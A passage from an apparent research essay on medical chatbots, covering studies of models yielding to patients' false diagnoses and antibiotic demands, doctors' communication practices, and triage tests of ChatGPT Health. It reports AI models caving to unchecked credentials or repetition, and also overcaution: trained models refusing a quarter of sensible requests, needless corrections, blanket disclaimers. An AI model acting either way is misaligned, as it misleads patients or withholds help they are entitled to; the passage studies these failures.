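Sonnet 5 had fewer mistakes to correct, but that explains only part of the difference. It started out wrong in about 40% of conversations, and patients with the correct answer persuaded it roughly one time in six. Llama started out wrong in about 71% and switched to the correct answer in nearly three quarters of those. But Llama adopted correct beliefs only 4.9 percentage points more often than closely related wrong ones. Patients could therefore persuade it easily whether or not they were right, while Sonnet 5 seldom accepted even a correct suggestion.

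Rewarding a model just for standing firm would make Sonnet 5's problem worse. If a test included only mistaken patients, a model that ignored every patient would get full marks.

### Whether the model has already answered

The timing of a false claim also matters. Users can make one in their first message, for instance by asking "This is just a migraine, isn't it?", or they can wait for an answer and dispute it. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 500 health questions from US government websites, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked.

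Besides the timing, they varied whether users said they were a layperson, nurse, medical student or physician, and what evidence came with the claim (none, one made-up article, or made-up guidelines and an appeal to expert consensus). They also varied whether the model's standing instructions contained the correct answer. They ran each of the 48 combinations ten times for every question and model, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

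The models accepted the user's false claim 6.99% of the time when the user challenged a correct answer, and 2.53% of the time when the claim was in the first message. Putting the correct answer in the models' instructions lowered the rate after a challenge only slightly, to 6.30%. These rates are lower than in the diagnosis experiment, probably because Ping and colleagues asked factual questions with a known answer and challenged each correct answer once, while a diagnostic case leaves more room for doubt.

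Models were more likely to give in to a challenge when the user claimed medical expertise. Compared with a layperson, the odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a user claiming to be a physician, 2.19 times for a medical student, and 1.23 times for a nurse. Some deference to physicians is defensible because they are usually better informed, but it is harder to see why a medical student should have nearly twice the influence of a nurse. Nobody checked these credentials, and a worried user could easily invent one.

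Made-up evidence had opposite effects depending on when it appeared. In the user's first message, made-up guidelines raised the rate at which models gave in from 1.99% without evidence to 3.08%. After the model had answered, the same guidelines lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67%. The written reasoning of two models suggests why. When they had already answered, they spent more of their reasoning assessing the user's claim and its source. They gave in more often when they reasoned more about their own earlier answer, and did so about 77% of the time when this took up more than 40% of the text. This is only an association, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

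In both experiments, a bare objection was surprisingly effective. Unlike a fake guideline, "Are you sure?" gives the model nothing to check except its own answer.

SycEval, a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, used questions from the same collection but found the opposite pattern, with models giving in more when the false claim came first. The choice of models may explain much of the difference. SycEval tested three closed models, while Ping and colleagues tested five open ones. Even among those five, GPT-OSS-120B gave in slightly more often to claims in the first message (0.81%) than to later challenges (0.41%).

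The set-up also affects the results. SycEval didn't give its models the correct answer in advance. When Ping and colleagues left it out of their trials, the difference between late and early claims fell from nearly fivefold to about twofold. Adding the made-up guidelines also narrowed the gap. Neither change reversed the order, so they can't fully explain why the studies disagree. Developers should test both early and late claims rather than assume that either is safer.

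### A target with two halves

The findings on doctors and models suggest that when a user offers a possible diagnosis, however tentatively, the chatbot should discuss it openly and say what in the user's account supports it, what counts against it and what would settle the matter. They also suggest that if the user objects to the assessment, the chatbot should ask why and revise it when the reply contains new clinical information, such as a symptom, test result or failed treatment. It shouldn't revise the assessment just because the user repeats the claim, says they are a doctor or reports that another chatbot agrees.

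A patient's suggestion can be right even if it adds no new facts, because the chatbot may have overlooked that diagnosis. The chatbot should compare a new suggestion with all the information it already has, and change its assessment if the suggestion fits better. Once it has done that properly, the patient repeating the suggestion is no further reason to change the assessment.

For the man with chest pains, the chatbot would mention his worry about his heart and say that his family history is a reason to take it seriously. It would add that the pain's link with food and his playing volleyball without pain suggest a digestive problem. But the chatbot can't examine him or record his heart's activity, so it shouldn't rule out a heart problem and should tell him to see a doctor. The Dutch doctor could reassure him more firmly because the physical examination had provided evidence, and a chatbot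 without that evidence would have no basis for the same confidence.

In Riley's case, it would have asked what his tests showed and whether his oncologist knew what he feared. If he had reported the results accurately, it would have told him they showed no sign of Richter's transformation. That might not have changed his mind, since messages from two specialists didn't, but at least he wouldn't have had a report that seemed to prove him right.

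It is less clear whether a chatbot should ask for a candidate diagnosis when the user hasn't offered one. Some patients keep their theory to themselves because they want an independent opinion, which is a sensible precaution with a model that tends to agree with its users. The chatbot could give its assessment first and then ask, "Was there something in particular you were worried about?" The user would get an opinion that their theory hasn't influenced, and the chatbot could still address the worry. The drawback is that any disagreement would come after the answer, when Ping and colleagues' models were more likely to give in.

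The first half rests on descriptive evidence from recordings, which show patients' ideas going unanswered and a doctor answering them well. The second half addresses a fault found in two experiments, but neither tested the remedy. They also didn't have the patient report a genuine new finding, so they can't show whether a model that sticks to its answer would change it when it should. Developers will also have to watch for side effects of other training, since making models warmer can lead them to endorse more false beliefs.

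### When doctors have dismissed the right answer

This target is hardest to meet with patients who have rare diseases. Manoranjan and colleagues based their rare-disease persona on research showing that such patients often wait a long time for a diagnosis and learn to argue their own case. For example, a woman might have had joint pain and exhaustion for six years. Five doctors have put it down to stress, but she is sure she has a rare inherited disorder. If she is right, a chatbot that insists stress is more likely will dismiss her just as the doctors did.

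The chatbot should start by treating her history as evidence. Six years of symptoms, normal results on some tests and several failed treatments all bear on the diagnosis, and the chatbot should ask about them when she says "no doctor takes me seriously". This also makes the 43.0% figure harder to interpret. The simulated patients couldn't add symptoms or test results, but a long illness that many doctors have failed to explain is weak evidence against a common cause. Some of the models' shifts towards the rare-disease persona may therefore have been more reasonable than they look, though this doesn't justify accepting a disease that doesn't exist.

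The chatbot can also explain that an unlikely diagnosis may still be worth checking. It might tell her that the inherited disorder is less likely than a common cause, but that two features of her account fit it and nobody seems to have looked for it. It could then suggest asking for a referral and help her write a one-page summary for the specialist. Suggesting a referral only makes sense if something in her account supports the diagnosis, since patients also press for tests they don't need.

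Some patients will be right but have no evidence beyond their own conviction. The target fails them, at least at first, because the chatbot will tell them that their idea is unlikely. It can limit the harm by adding that the diagnosis isn't ruled out and telling them which new symptom or result would change its assessment. Giving in wouldn't help these patients persuade a specialist, even if they found it more pleasant. Their doctors would have no reason to take notice of a chatbot that also agrees with people who think they have Vorliera syndrome.

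## When the patient wants a treatment that is not needed: the antibiotics studies

When a mother tells the doctor that her son has strep throat, she is offering a candidate diagnosis, but the doctor may also hear a request for antibiotics. Most coughs, colds and sore throats come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect. *Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care for Respiratory Illness* (Kronman, Gerber and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that about a third of antibiotic prescriptions for American children with respiratory infections are probably inappropriate, or more than 10 million prescriptions a year. Tanya Stivers, Rita Mangione-Smith, John Heritage and their colleagues have spent two decades studying how much of this inappropriate prescribing comes from the way parents and doctors talk.

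### A request that few parents make outright

The team used recordings and surveys to study ordinary paediatric visits. Barnes and Woods list Stivers's analyses of 360 American children seen by 14 doctors, two later studies of 522 children seen by 38 doctors, and a 2015 study of 1,194 children seen by 28 doctors.

Parents rarely asked for antibiotics. *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children* (Cabral, Horwood and colleagues, 2019) summarises the two points at which Stivers found that doctors sensed a wish for them anyway. The first is the opening, when a parent may say "chest infection", or describe a cough in a way that implies one, and so name an illness that antibiotics treat. A parent who says only that the child has been coughing for a week leaves the doctor to find out what is wrong. The second comes after the doctor has recommended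 something else, when the parent may say nothing, ask a question or raise an obstacle. Even silence can feel like pressure, because a recommendation normally needs some sign of acceptance.

Doctors often misread these signals. In the American studies, they prescribed more when they thought the parent expected antibiotics, but what parents actually expected didn't predict prescribing. A parent who suggests a diagnosis may want to show that the visit was justified, or to hear that the child isn't seriously ill. So doctors write some needless prescriptions for parents who weren't asking for antibiotics. But the link between perceived pressure and prescribing is only an association, and a doctor who has just written a doubtful prescription has a reason to remember the parent as insistent.

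Cabral and colleagues found a different pattern in England, where they coded 56 videos of 2013 visits with 13 clinicians. In 41 visits the parent's opening implied no wish for antibiotics, and in 11 of those the parent suggested a virus or some other illness that wouldn't need them. Two of the 15 parents whose openings did imply such a wish left with antibiotics, compared with seven of the 23 who only described symptoms. One mother, told that her daughter didn't need antibiotics, replied that "to be honest I'd rather she didn't" have them.

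A parent's resistance seemed to produce a prescription in only one of the English visits. The GP had advised waiting five days, and the father asked what to do after that, since same-day appointments were hard to get. The GP gave him a prescription to use later if needed. In 11 of the 12 visits that ended with antibiotics, the clinician pointed to a specific sign, such as a noise in the chest. Cabral and colleagues conclude that the signs drove the prescribing. But a clinician who was giving in would probably mention a sign too, and 15 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect of what parents said.

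In a study by Wang of visits for 187 children in China, listed by Barnes and Woods, caregivers requested antibiotics more overtly than parents did in the American recordings. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get antibiotics is more like these caregivers than the American parents. The chatbot doesn't have to guess what this user wants, though it may still have to find out why. If a user only mentions that the mucus has turned green, the chatbot could make the American doctors' mistake of arguing against a request that nobody has made.

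### Ways of saying no

The best-known practice from this research is online commentary, in which doctors describe what they are finding as they examine a patient. While examining a child, a doctor might say, "Her ears look fine," and then, "No redness in the throat." Heritage and Stivers described the practice in 1999 from visits by 335 patients to 19 doctors. By the time the doctor says that antibiotics aren't needed, the parent has already heard several reasons, which are hard to dispute because only the doctor could see inside the ear.

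Commentary can also work against the doctor. A remark like "That ear's a bit red" supports prescribing antibiotics, and the doctor may then have to argue against them. An English GP had the opposite problem in one of Cabral's recordings. The GP told a mother that her daughter's chest was completely clear, then recommended antibiotics because the girl had chest pain. The mother questioned this, asking, "Because she's complaining about pain?"

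Another practice is to recommend a treatment before ruling out antibiotics. A doctor who starts with "She doesn't need antibiotics" has refused one treatment without yet offering another, and Stivers found that parents resisted recommendations against a treatment more than recommendations for one. So the doctor might begin, "Give her paracetamol for the sore throat and plenty to drink," and only then add, "Antibiotics won't help with this, because it's a virus."

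The advice on what to do instead of antibiotics also has to be specific. One English nurse practitioner's whole recommendation was "I think let's see how he goes", which gives a worried parent little to do and may suggest that the visit was a waste of time. A clinician who names a remedy and explains what it is for and how long to use it treats the illness as real, even though it needs no prescription.

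Finally, the doctor says what to do if the child gets worse: "If she still has a fever on Friday, or she's breathing fast, bring her back and I'll look at her again." This is a form of safety-netting, and it also makes clear that the refusal applies only for today.

Doctors who talked in these ways prescribed fewer inappropriate antibiotics, but that doesn't show that the talk caused the difference. A doctor who has already decided against antibiotics will naturally report reassuring findings and suggest other remedies. To find out whether the practices help, researchers had to teach them to doctors.

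### Teaching the practices by distance learning

Kronman and colleagues, who included Heritage and Mangione-Smith, ran their trial in 19 American paediatric practices from November 2015 to June 2018. They randomly assigned the practices to four groups that started the programme at different times, so visits before each start date served as the comparison. The 57 clinicians saw 29,762 children in 72,723 visits for respiratory infections.

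The programme lasted 11 months. Clinicians first received online tutorials and webinars on communication and prescribing guidelines, and later three short videos to refresh the communication lessons. They also received four reports comparing their prescribing with that of the 20% of participants who prescribed least.

In the two to eight months after the programme ended, the probability of an antibiotic prescription was 7% lower than before it began (95% confidence interval 4% to 10%). A clinician who had prescribed antibiotics in 40 of every 100 visits would then prescribe them in about 37. The overall figure includes bacterial infections for which antibiotics are often appropriate. For viral infections, the probability fell by 40%. Prescribing for sore throats as a whole fell during the programme, but the reduction did not last.

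It is hard to tell which part of the programme reduced prescribing. All the clinicians received the reports, but 16 did not complete the training, including 14 who viewed none of it. Their prescribing fell by 7% overall and by 47% for viral infections, compared with 8% and 38% among clinicians who completed the training. The clinicians chose whether to train, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if the communication lessons had been the main cause, the clinicians who skipped them should have improved less. The trained group did better at avoiding second-choice antibiotics for ear infections, but probably more because they knew the guidelines than because they handled parents well.

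Kronman and colleagues also didn't record any visits, so nobody knows whether clinicians used what they learned. The tutorial focused on how to frame recommendations and follow-up plans, so the trial is even weaker evidence for online commentary.

Other trials leave the question open. Kronman and colleagues cite a European trial in 246 practices in which online communication training alone cut prescribing to adults by 9%. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a review of 17 trials, ranks communication training and rapid tests in the clinic as the most effective measures. But "communication training" covers many things, and doesn't have to include the practices that Stivers and her colleagues identified. Fiks, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling an Evidence Based Pediatric Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, tried lessons on prescribing,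 feedback reports and local champions across five American health systems, and found no significant effect on prescribing overall. The apparent lack of communication training may be one reason, and another may be that 41% of the clinicians ignored the lessons and reports completely.

A trial supports a package that included these practices, but the evidence for each practice alone is correlational. Building them into a chatbot is still a reasonable bet with little downside, since none of them requires the chatbot to withhold anything true.

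### What models do when pressed

A chatbot usually can't prescribe a drug, but it can agree that the drug is needed, explain how to get it or supply arguments for it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested how readily models comply with requests that make no sense, such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. They used 50 pairs of drug names that the models could match correctly when asked. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Of the five models, Llama3-70B refused the most requests, at 21.

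The models did much better when Chen and colleagues told them that they could refuse and reminded them to recall what they knew about the drugs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-8B also refused more often, but mostly without explaining why, which would not clear up a patient's confusion. Further training on 300 examples raised GPT-4o-mini's refusals from 12% to 100% on a new set of cancer drugs. However, the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a trained Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, but patients would complain about a pharmacist who turned away a quarter of their sensible questions.

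Those models are now old, and later studies have tested newer ones under more realistic pressure. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor in October 2025. In one scenario, a simulated 35-year-old patient with eight days of facial pain and congestion, but no sign of a bacterial infection, kept pressing for antibiotics for ten exchanges. The models had the relevant guideline in their instructions but agreed to prescribe in 37.9% of conversations.

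The models varied enormously around this average. Across this and two other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 refused every request for antibiotics but agreed to about half the requests for an unnecessary head scan. It made very little difference whether the patient expressed fear, cited a friend's experience or a supposed journal article, or simply insisted.

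Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, found a steeper rise in agreement with 20 models and 600 scripted conversations, a third of them about medicines or treatments. The models endorsed the patient's unsafe belief in 5.9% of first replies, 58.5% of replies after the patient appealed to personal experience, and 75.7% by the fifth message. The scoring was strict, since an answer that supported the belief counted as agreement even if it added sound warnings. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the average endorsement rate over all five replies from 58.0% to 43.9%.

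Models do far better with patients who don't keep pressing them to give in. In *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) took 692 English and Chinese consultations, some real and some role-played, and stopped each at a point where the patient said something difficult. Eleven models then wrote the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and human annotators checked them.

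| What the patient did | Consultations | Failed replies from 11 models | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave contradictory information | 91 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Stated a medical falsehood as fact | 65 | 25 | 3.5% |
| Proposed their own diagnosis or treatment | 275 | 40 | 1.3% |
| Refused or questioned the doctor's advice | 261 | 24 | 0.8% |

GPT-5 failed only twice, while Llama-3.1-8B accounted for 68 of the 189 failures. When statements contradicted each other, models often accepted one without asking which was right. The models corrected only four of the 189 failures when Li and colleagues let the conversations continue with a simulated patient.

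Warning the models about all four failures made those failures much less common, but it also led the models to correct patients who had said nothing wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fell from 14 to 5, while its needless corrections in 352 unproblematic consultations rose from none to 23. DeepSeek-chat's needless corrections rose from none to 58. Patients could find such a chatbot tiresome, or start to doubt things that were true.

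The two pressure tests can't show whether a model refuses well. Joy and Farhan's patients follow a script, and Peng and colleagues told theirs never to accept a refusal, so a model that offered good advice on relieving symptoms would get the same next message as one that just said no. But the practices Stivers and her colleagues studied are meant to change what the patient does next, so testing them would take real people or simulated patients who can be satisfied. The automated judges in Peng's study also missed some evasion. They recorded no conversations in which the model dodged the request, while two physicians who read 95 of the same conversations found dodging in 5% and 11% of them.

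### A two-day cold

A man tells a chatbot that he has had a cold for two days and asks how to get antibiotics. The chatbot could refuse flatly: "Antibiotics don't work against colds, so I can't help you get them. Please rest and see a doctor if you're concerned." It would be right about antibiotics, but the man would still feel ill, wouldn't know when to be concerned, and could ask another chatbot the same question.

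The chatbot could also give in by saying, "Many online clinics can prescribe the same day. Mention the sinus pressure and the green mucus, since doctors look for signs of bacterial infection." This answers his question and coaches him to pressure a doctor in the way that doctors find hard to resist. He may not need a doctor at all where pharmacies supply antibiotics without a new prescription.

A better reply starts by asking whether he has a fever, trouble breathing, chest pain or any other illness, and what made him think of antibiotics. He answers that he is healthy and has no fever or trouble breathing, but his mucus has turned green and he is flying to his sister's wedding on Saturday. The chatbot can now deal with the wedding:

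"Paracetamol will help with the aches, and a decongestant spray before take-off can ease the pressure in your ears. Antibiotics wouldn't get you better by Saturday, because a two-day cold is almost always a virus, even when the mucus is green. They could also give you diarrhoea on the trip. If you're no better after ten days, or you improve and then get worse, you should see a doctor, because antibiotics might help then. If you become short of breath, you need medical help straight away."

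This follows the order in the research: something specific to do, then the reason for no antibiotics, then a plan. Asking about his reason follows from the finding that doctors misjudge what parents want, though Kronman and colleagues don't describe it as part of the trial's programme. If he presses again without adding anything new, the chatbot can repeat its answer in a sentence and ask what still worries him.

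*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) suggests that the explanation matters. In the study, 200 adults in Bangalore saw pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Doctors in India often go against the guidelines by treating these with antibiotics, antidiarrhoeal drugs and injections. Most of the first 100 people preferred a chatbot that overprescribed to one that followed the guidelines. For the other 100, the guideline-following chatbot also acknowledged the usual treatment and briefly explained why it wasn't recommended, and more of them preferred it. In the cold transcript, that explanation came before the recommended treatment, the reverse of the American order, and the study didn't compare the two orders. People were also choosing for an imaginary patient, which is easier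 than accepting a refusal when they are ill themselves.

The same man may need antibiotics on day 12 if his facial pain is getting worse, so developers should test a chatbot on patients like him as well as on people whose request for antibiotics it should refuse.

### Online commentary with nothing to examine

A chatbot can't listen to a patient's chest and report that it sounds clear, but it can do something similar by commenting on the patient's answers as they arrive. When the man says that he has no fever and is breathing normally, it might reply, "Those are both good signs," before asking its next question. This would give him some warning that he may not need treatment, as a doctor's comments during a child's examination do for a parent.

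A chatbot's comments on symptoms would lack much of the force of a doctor's comments during an examination. A doctor looking into an ear has evidence that the parent can't get, while a patient who tells a chatbot he has no fever already knows that fact. The chatbot can only add what the fact means, so it should say, "No fever after two days makes a bacterial infection less likely." A thermometer reading or a clear photograph of a throat would give it more to comment on, although the patient would still be doing the examining.

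If a chatbot calls each answer reassuring, the patient may also decide that the next symptom isn't worth mentioning. This danger is smaller with in-person commentary. Models can also reassure patients about the wrong things. Li and colleagues inserted 50 abnormal measurements into conversations in which the patient seemed unconcerned. They modelled these on a role-played consultation in which the patient reported a blood sugar of 800, a dangerously high level, and thought it was under control. Llama-3.3-70B did not flag 35 of the 50, and in 28 of those cases it told the patient that all was well. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not flag two.

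A chatbot should therefore ask about the danger signs before offering commentary, and then tie each remark to something the patient has reported. No study has tested whether this makes people more willing to go without antibiotics. A developer could test this by giving half of a chatbot's users the commentary and the other half only the conclusion, then asking a week later who had taken antibiotics and who had needed a doctor.

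## Saying what is not known: how doctors and chatbots give uncertain diagnoses

A chatbot can tell a man with a two-day cold that he almost certainly has a virus. Most complaints leave more doubt, and the chatbot has to choose how much of it to express and in what words. Doctors make the same choice whenever they give a diagnosis, and researchers have recorded how they do it in several countries.

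### British, Finnish and American diagnoses

The British doctors Heath recorded in the 1970s and 1980s mostly stated the diagnosis as fact. According to Barnes and Woods, the patients answered with a word or two, or not at all, even when the doctor left them room to speak. Heath called this an "extraordinary passivity". Patients said more if the doctor sounded unsure or if the diagnosis didn't fit what they had been thinking, but they still treated their own opinion as worth less than the doctor's.

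*Authority and accountability* (Peräkylä, 1998) found that in over 100 Finnish consultations, some doctors said "It is X", some said "It seems to be X", and others described the observations that led them to the diagnosis. The flat statement was the most common, but doctors usually made it right after the physical examination, when the patient had just watched them look into the ear or press on the stomach. They explained their evidence when some time had passed since the examination, when they had doubts, or when the patient seemed to have a different idea of what was wrong.

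By that standard, a chatbot should nearly always give the evidence for its diagnosis. Its user hasn't watched it examine anything, so she can't tell whether the diagnosis is based on the rash she described or only on how common such rashes are.

Heritage and McArthur (2019), in *The diagnostic moment*, looked at 201 conditions that doctors treated in 255 American visits recorded from 2003 to 2005. The doctors stated a diagnosis for only 53% of the conditions. They hedged or otherwise showed doubt in 66% of the diagnoses they gave, and gave 30% of them without looking at the patient. Heritage and McArthur suggest that doctors and patients now care more about the treatment than about the name of the illness.

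Barnes and Woods see a shift over time in these studies, from doctors relying on their authority without explanation to doctors giving reasons for their conclusions. They may be right, but the three sets of recordings come from different countries as well as different decades, and Finnish doctors may always have given reasons.

The studies agree that patients say more when the doctor expresses doubt or gives reasons. In the 71 Finnish diagnoses Peräkylä examined in *Agency and authority* (2002), patients talked about the diagnosis more often when the doctor had stated the evidence for it. Some agreed, while others described more symptoms, discussed what the evidence meant, or rejected the diagnosis. But they still treated the doctor as the final authority on medical reasoning.

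The Finnish findings don't prove that giving reasons makes patients talk. Doctors gave reasons partly because a patient already seemed to disagree, and such patients have more to say. Hedging alone doesn't seem to be enough to get patients to talk, since American patients said little or nothing after 59% of diagnoses, most of which the doctor had hedged. But a reason at least gives the patient something to correct. If the doctor says, "It only hurts when you move, so it's probably a muscle", a patient who also has the pain at rest can say so. If the doctor says only "It might be a muscle", she may not realize that the pain at rest matters.

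In a study that Barnes and Woods cite, Lindell found that Danish patients sometimes returned to a symptom that the diagnosis hadn't explained. Lindell thinks they were usually trying to get missing information before the visit ended, not resisting the diagnosis. A chatbot could tell users which of their symptoms its explanation doesn't account for, so they don't have to bring them up again.

### A word, a number, a reason or a plan

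Advice to "express uncertainty" can mean at least four things. Suppose a girl has had stomach pain for three weeks and the doctor suspects constipation. The doctor can use a hedging word ("It might be constipation") or a probability ("Nine times out of ten, this is constipation"). The doctor can also give a reason for doubt ("Constipation doesn't usually wake children at night, and she's been waking up") or a plan for what to do despite the doubt ("Try this for a week, and bring her back sooner if she starts vomiting").

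Hedging words are an easy way to express doubt, but patients can easily miss them. *The pragmatics of diagnostic uncertainty* analysed 16 role-played consultations. In the ones linked to a diagnostic error, clinicians expressed doubt indirectly, through hesitations, false starts and long introductory phrases. A patient may take these for politeness or a habit of speech and think the diagnosis is settled. The clinicians also relied heavily on evidence, apparently to avoid committing themselves, so a list of findings can hide doubt as well as explain it. With only 16 role-plays, the link to error is tentative, and the difficulty of the cases may explain both the hesitation and the errors.

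Patients nevertheless seem to prefer indirect hedges to plain admissions of uncertainty. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies. In one of them, an American experiment by Bhise, 71 parents read about a case of stomach pain that had lasted three weeks. They found a doctor who said "not sure" less trustworthy and less competent than one who said "most likely". They responded well to a doctor who named the diseases that could be causing the pain. Patients may therefore prefer the wording they are most likely to overlook, which is a problem for anyone who trains a chatbot on users' ratings.

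A probability is precise, but patients may not know what to do with it. In American recordings of doctors giving test results, patients who heard a bare number often had to ask what it meant. A chatbot's probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that diagnoses it calls 90% likely should be right about 90% of the time. Developers can't get calibrated probabilities just by asking a model how confident it is, because its answer changes with the wording of the question.

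Reasons for doubt and plans are more useful to the patient because they concern her own case. From them she learns which facts matter and what to do if the doctor is wrong.

### How doctors tell patients when to come back

Most research on plans concerns safety-netting, which is telling patients what to watch for and when and where to get help. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, coded 318 recorded consultations with 23 British GPs. The GPs voiced some doubt about the diagnosis for 46% of the problems discussed, but gave a likely duration for only 23%. They gave safety-netting advice in about two thirds of the consultations, covering 46% of the problems. One GP gave it for 18% of problems and another for 90%, so whether patients get this advice depends a good deal on which doctor they see.

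The advice was often too vague to act on. Just over half of it mentioned only "problems" or getting worse, with no particular symptom, and 78% gave no deadline for seeking help. Advice at the end of the visit was the vaguest. When one GP said, "Any problems, then you know where we are," the patient replied, "Don't say things like that." Patients usually just said "yeah" or "OK", which is poor evidence that they knew what to look for, and they asked questions about the advice for fewer than one problem in ten.

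*Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) later tested what patients remembered from 96 calls. GPs gave safety-netting advice in 60% of them. Of the 55 patients who had received advice and answered a question about it, 38 remembered receiving it. But 13 of the 35 patients who had received none also reported receiving it. Some may have been thinking of an earlier visit or a follow-up appointment. Only four of the 96 consultations included anything in writing. Patients resisted the advice or replied without addressing it about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth in the face-to-face recordings.

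Doctors who don't expect to see the patient again may be more careful to give safety-netting advice. *Safety-netting advice documentation in out-of-hours primary care* found such advice in 78% of 1,886 records from an English evening and weekend service, although only one in five gave a time for coming back if symptoms persisted. Doctors may give this advice more often than the records show, since the GPs in the 2019 recordings wrote down less than half of the advice they gave.

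A chatbot could easily do better on these measures, because it can put the advice in writing, name a day, and give the advice every time. But these studies count and describe safety-netting, and none of them measured whether patients who got specific advice came back sooner or came to less harm. The case for naming signs and dates therefore rests on a good argument, that patients can't follow advice that leaves them out, rather than on a trial.

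### Sounding sure and being right

Ayadi (2026), in *The Clinical Fingerprint*, compared three small open language models with physicians who had answered patients' questions in writing on a medical website. Each model answered 200 of those questions. Ayadi used software to score how certain each reply sounded and to count how often a model's claims contradicted the physician's.

| | Certainty of tone (0 to 1) | Claims that contradicted the physician |
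|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.75 | |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B, with extra medical training | 0.75 | 3.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 6.43% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 2.74% |

Mistral was the most hesitant of the three models. It hedged in 38% of its sentences, compared with about 26% for the physicians, and Ayadi likens it to an "anxious intern". Llama sounded almost as sure as the physicians but contradicted them more than twice as often as Mistral did. The medically trained model matched the physicians' tone exactly, but that may not be an advantage, because a model that is wrong more often than a physician should sound less sure.

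The physicians also got to the point faster. They wrote slightly less than one subordinate clause per main clause, while Mistral wrote 1.66, so a patient has to find the advice among its qualifications. The models tested were much smaller than the ones most people use, and whenever a model contradicted the physician, the software counted it as the model's mistake. No patients read the replies, so the scores describe the models' tone but not how a worried person would interpret it.

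Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis show that larger, leading models also differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the information to answer.

### Urgency advice from ChatGPT Health

For a person with symptoms, the most important uncertain judgement is often how soon to see a doctor. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, tested its advice on this. The researchers wrote 60 cases, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The chatbot was then given each case in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race, whether the patient had insurance, and whether someone played the symptoms down.

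ChatGPT Health gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of its answers about emergencies. The American Academy of Family Physicians notes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the tool also recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of the non-urgent cases. When the symptoms were played down, the odds of less urgent advice were nearly 12 times as high, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

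*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, describes one of the failures, which involved a patient with asthma. The chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

The 52% figure should be read with caution, however, because it comes from only four of the 60 cases, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Two were cases of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot answered 16 versions of each case and got 33 of the 64 answers wrong, but it got one of the four plain versions wrong. The test also made it choose one of four lettered options, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now,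 and did not let it ask questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the same 60 cases to six other leading models and varied the format:

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

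Every free answer that was rated "not urgent enough" included advice to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the two models that did the scoring put these answers under "within 24–48 hours", which made the free answers look the most dangerous. The scale also couldn't credit safety-netting, though 60% of the free answers made the next step depend on something the patient was to check or report.

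That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't make the answers safe. A person in diabetic ketoacidosis may be too confused to follow conditional advice, or have nothing at home to test with. The format can also affect whether a model recommends emergency care. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, three models nearly always failed to recommend it when they had to choose a letter, but did so in all 25 attempts when they could answer freely. The size of the problem is therefore still unclear, and settling it would take a test with real conversations. The format is less likely to explain the effect of played-down symptoms, since every version of a case used the same one.

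### A sore chest after moving house

A 38-year-old woman tells a chatbot that the left side of her chest hurts. The chatbot asks about emergency signs first, and she has none. She spent the weekend carrying boxes, and the sharp pain gets worse when she twists or presses on the spot. She has probably strained a muscle.

The chatbot could reply with a blanket disclaimer: "Chest pain can have many causes, some of them serious. I'm not a doctor and can't give a diagnosis. Please consult a healthcare professional if you are concerned." Every sentence is true, but none of them depends on what she said about her pain. She came because she didn't know whether to be concerned, and the reply leaves her to decide that herself.

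A confident reply would be more welcome: "This is a muscle strain from the lifting. Take ibuprofen, and it should settle within a week." That is likely to be right, but if it's wrong, she may blame any new chest pain on the strain and take another ibuprofen when she ought to call an ambulance.

The chatbot could instead say this:

"A strained muscle is the most likely cause, because the pain began after heavy lifting and gets worse when you press on it. But heart and lung problems can sometimes feel like this too, and I can't examine you or record your heart's activity. Please have a doctor check it today. Call an ambulance instead if the pain becomes heavy or tight, if it spreads to your arm, jaw or back, or if you feel breathless, sweaty or faint. If the doctor agrees that it's a strained muscle but it still hurts next Monday, go back."

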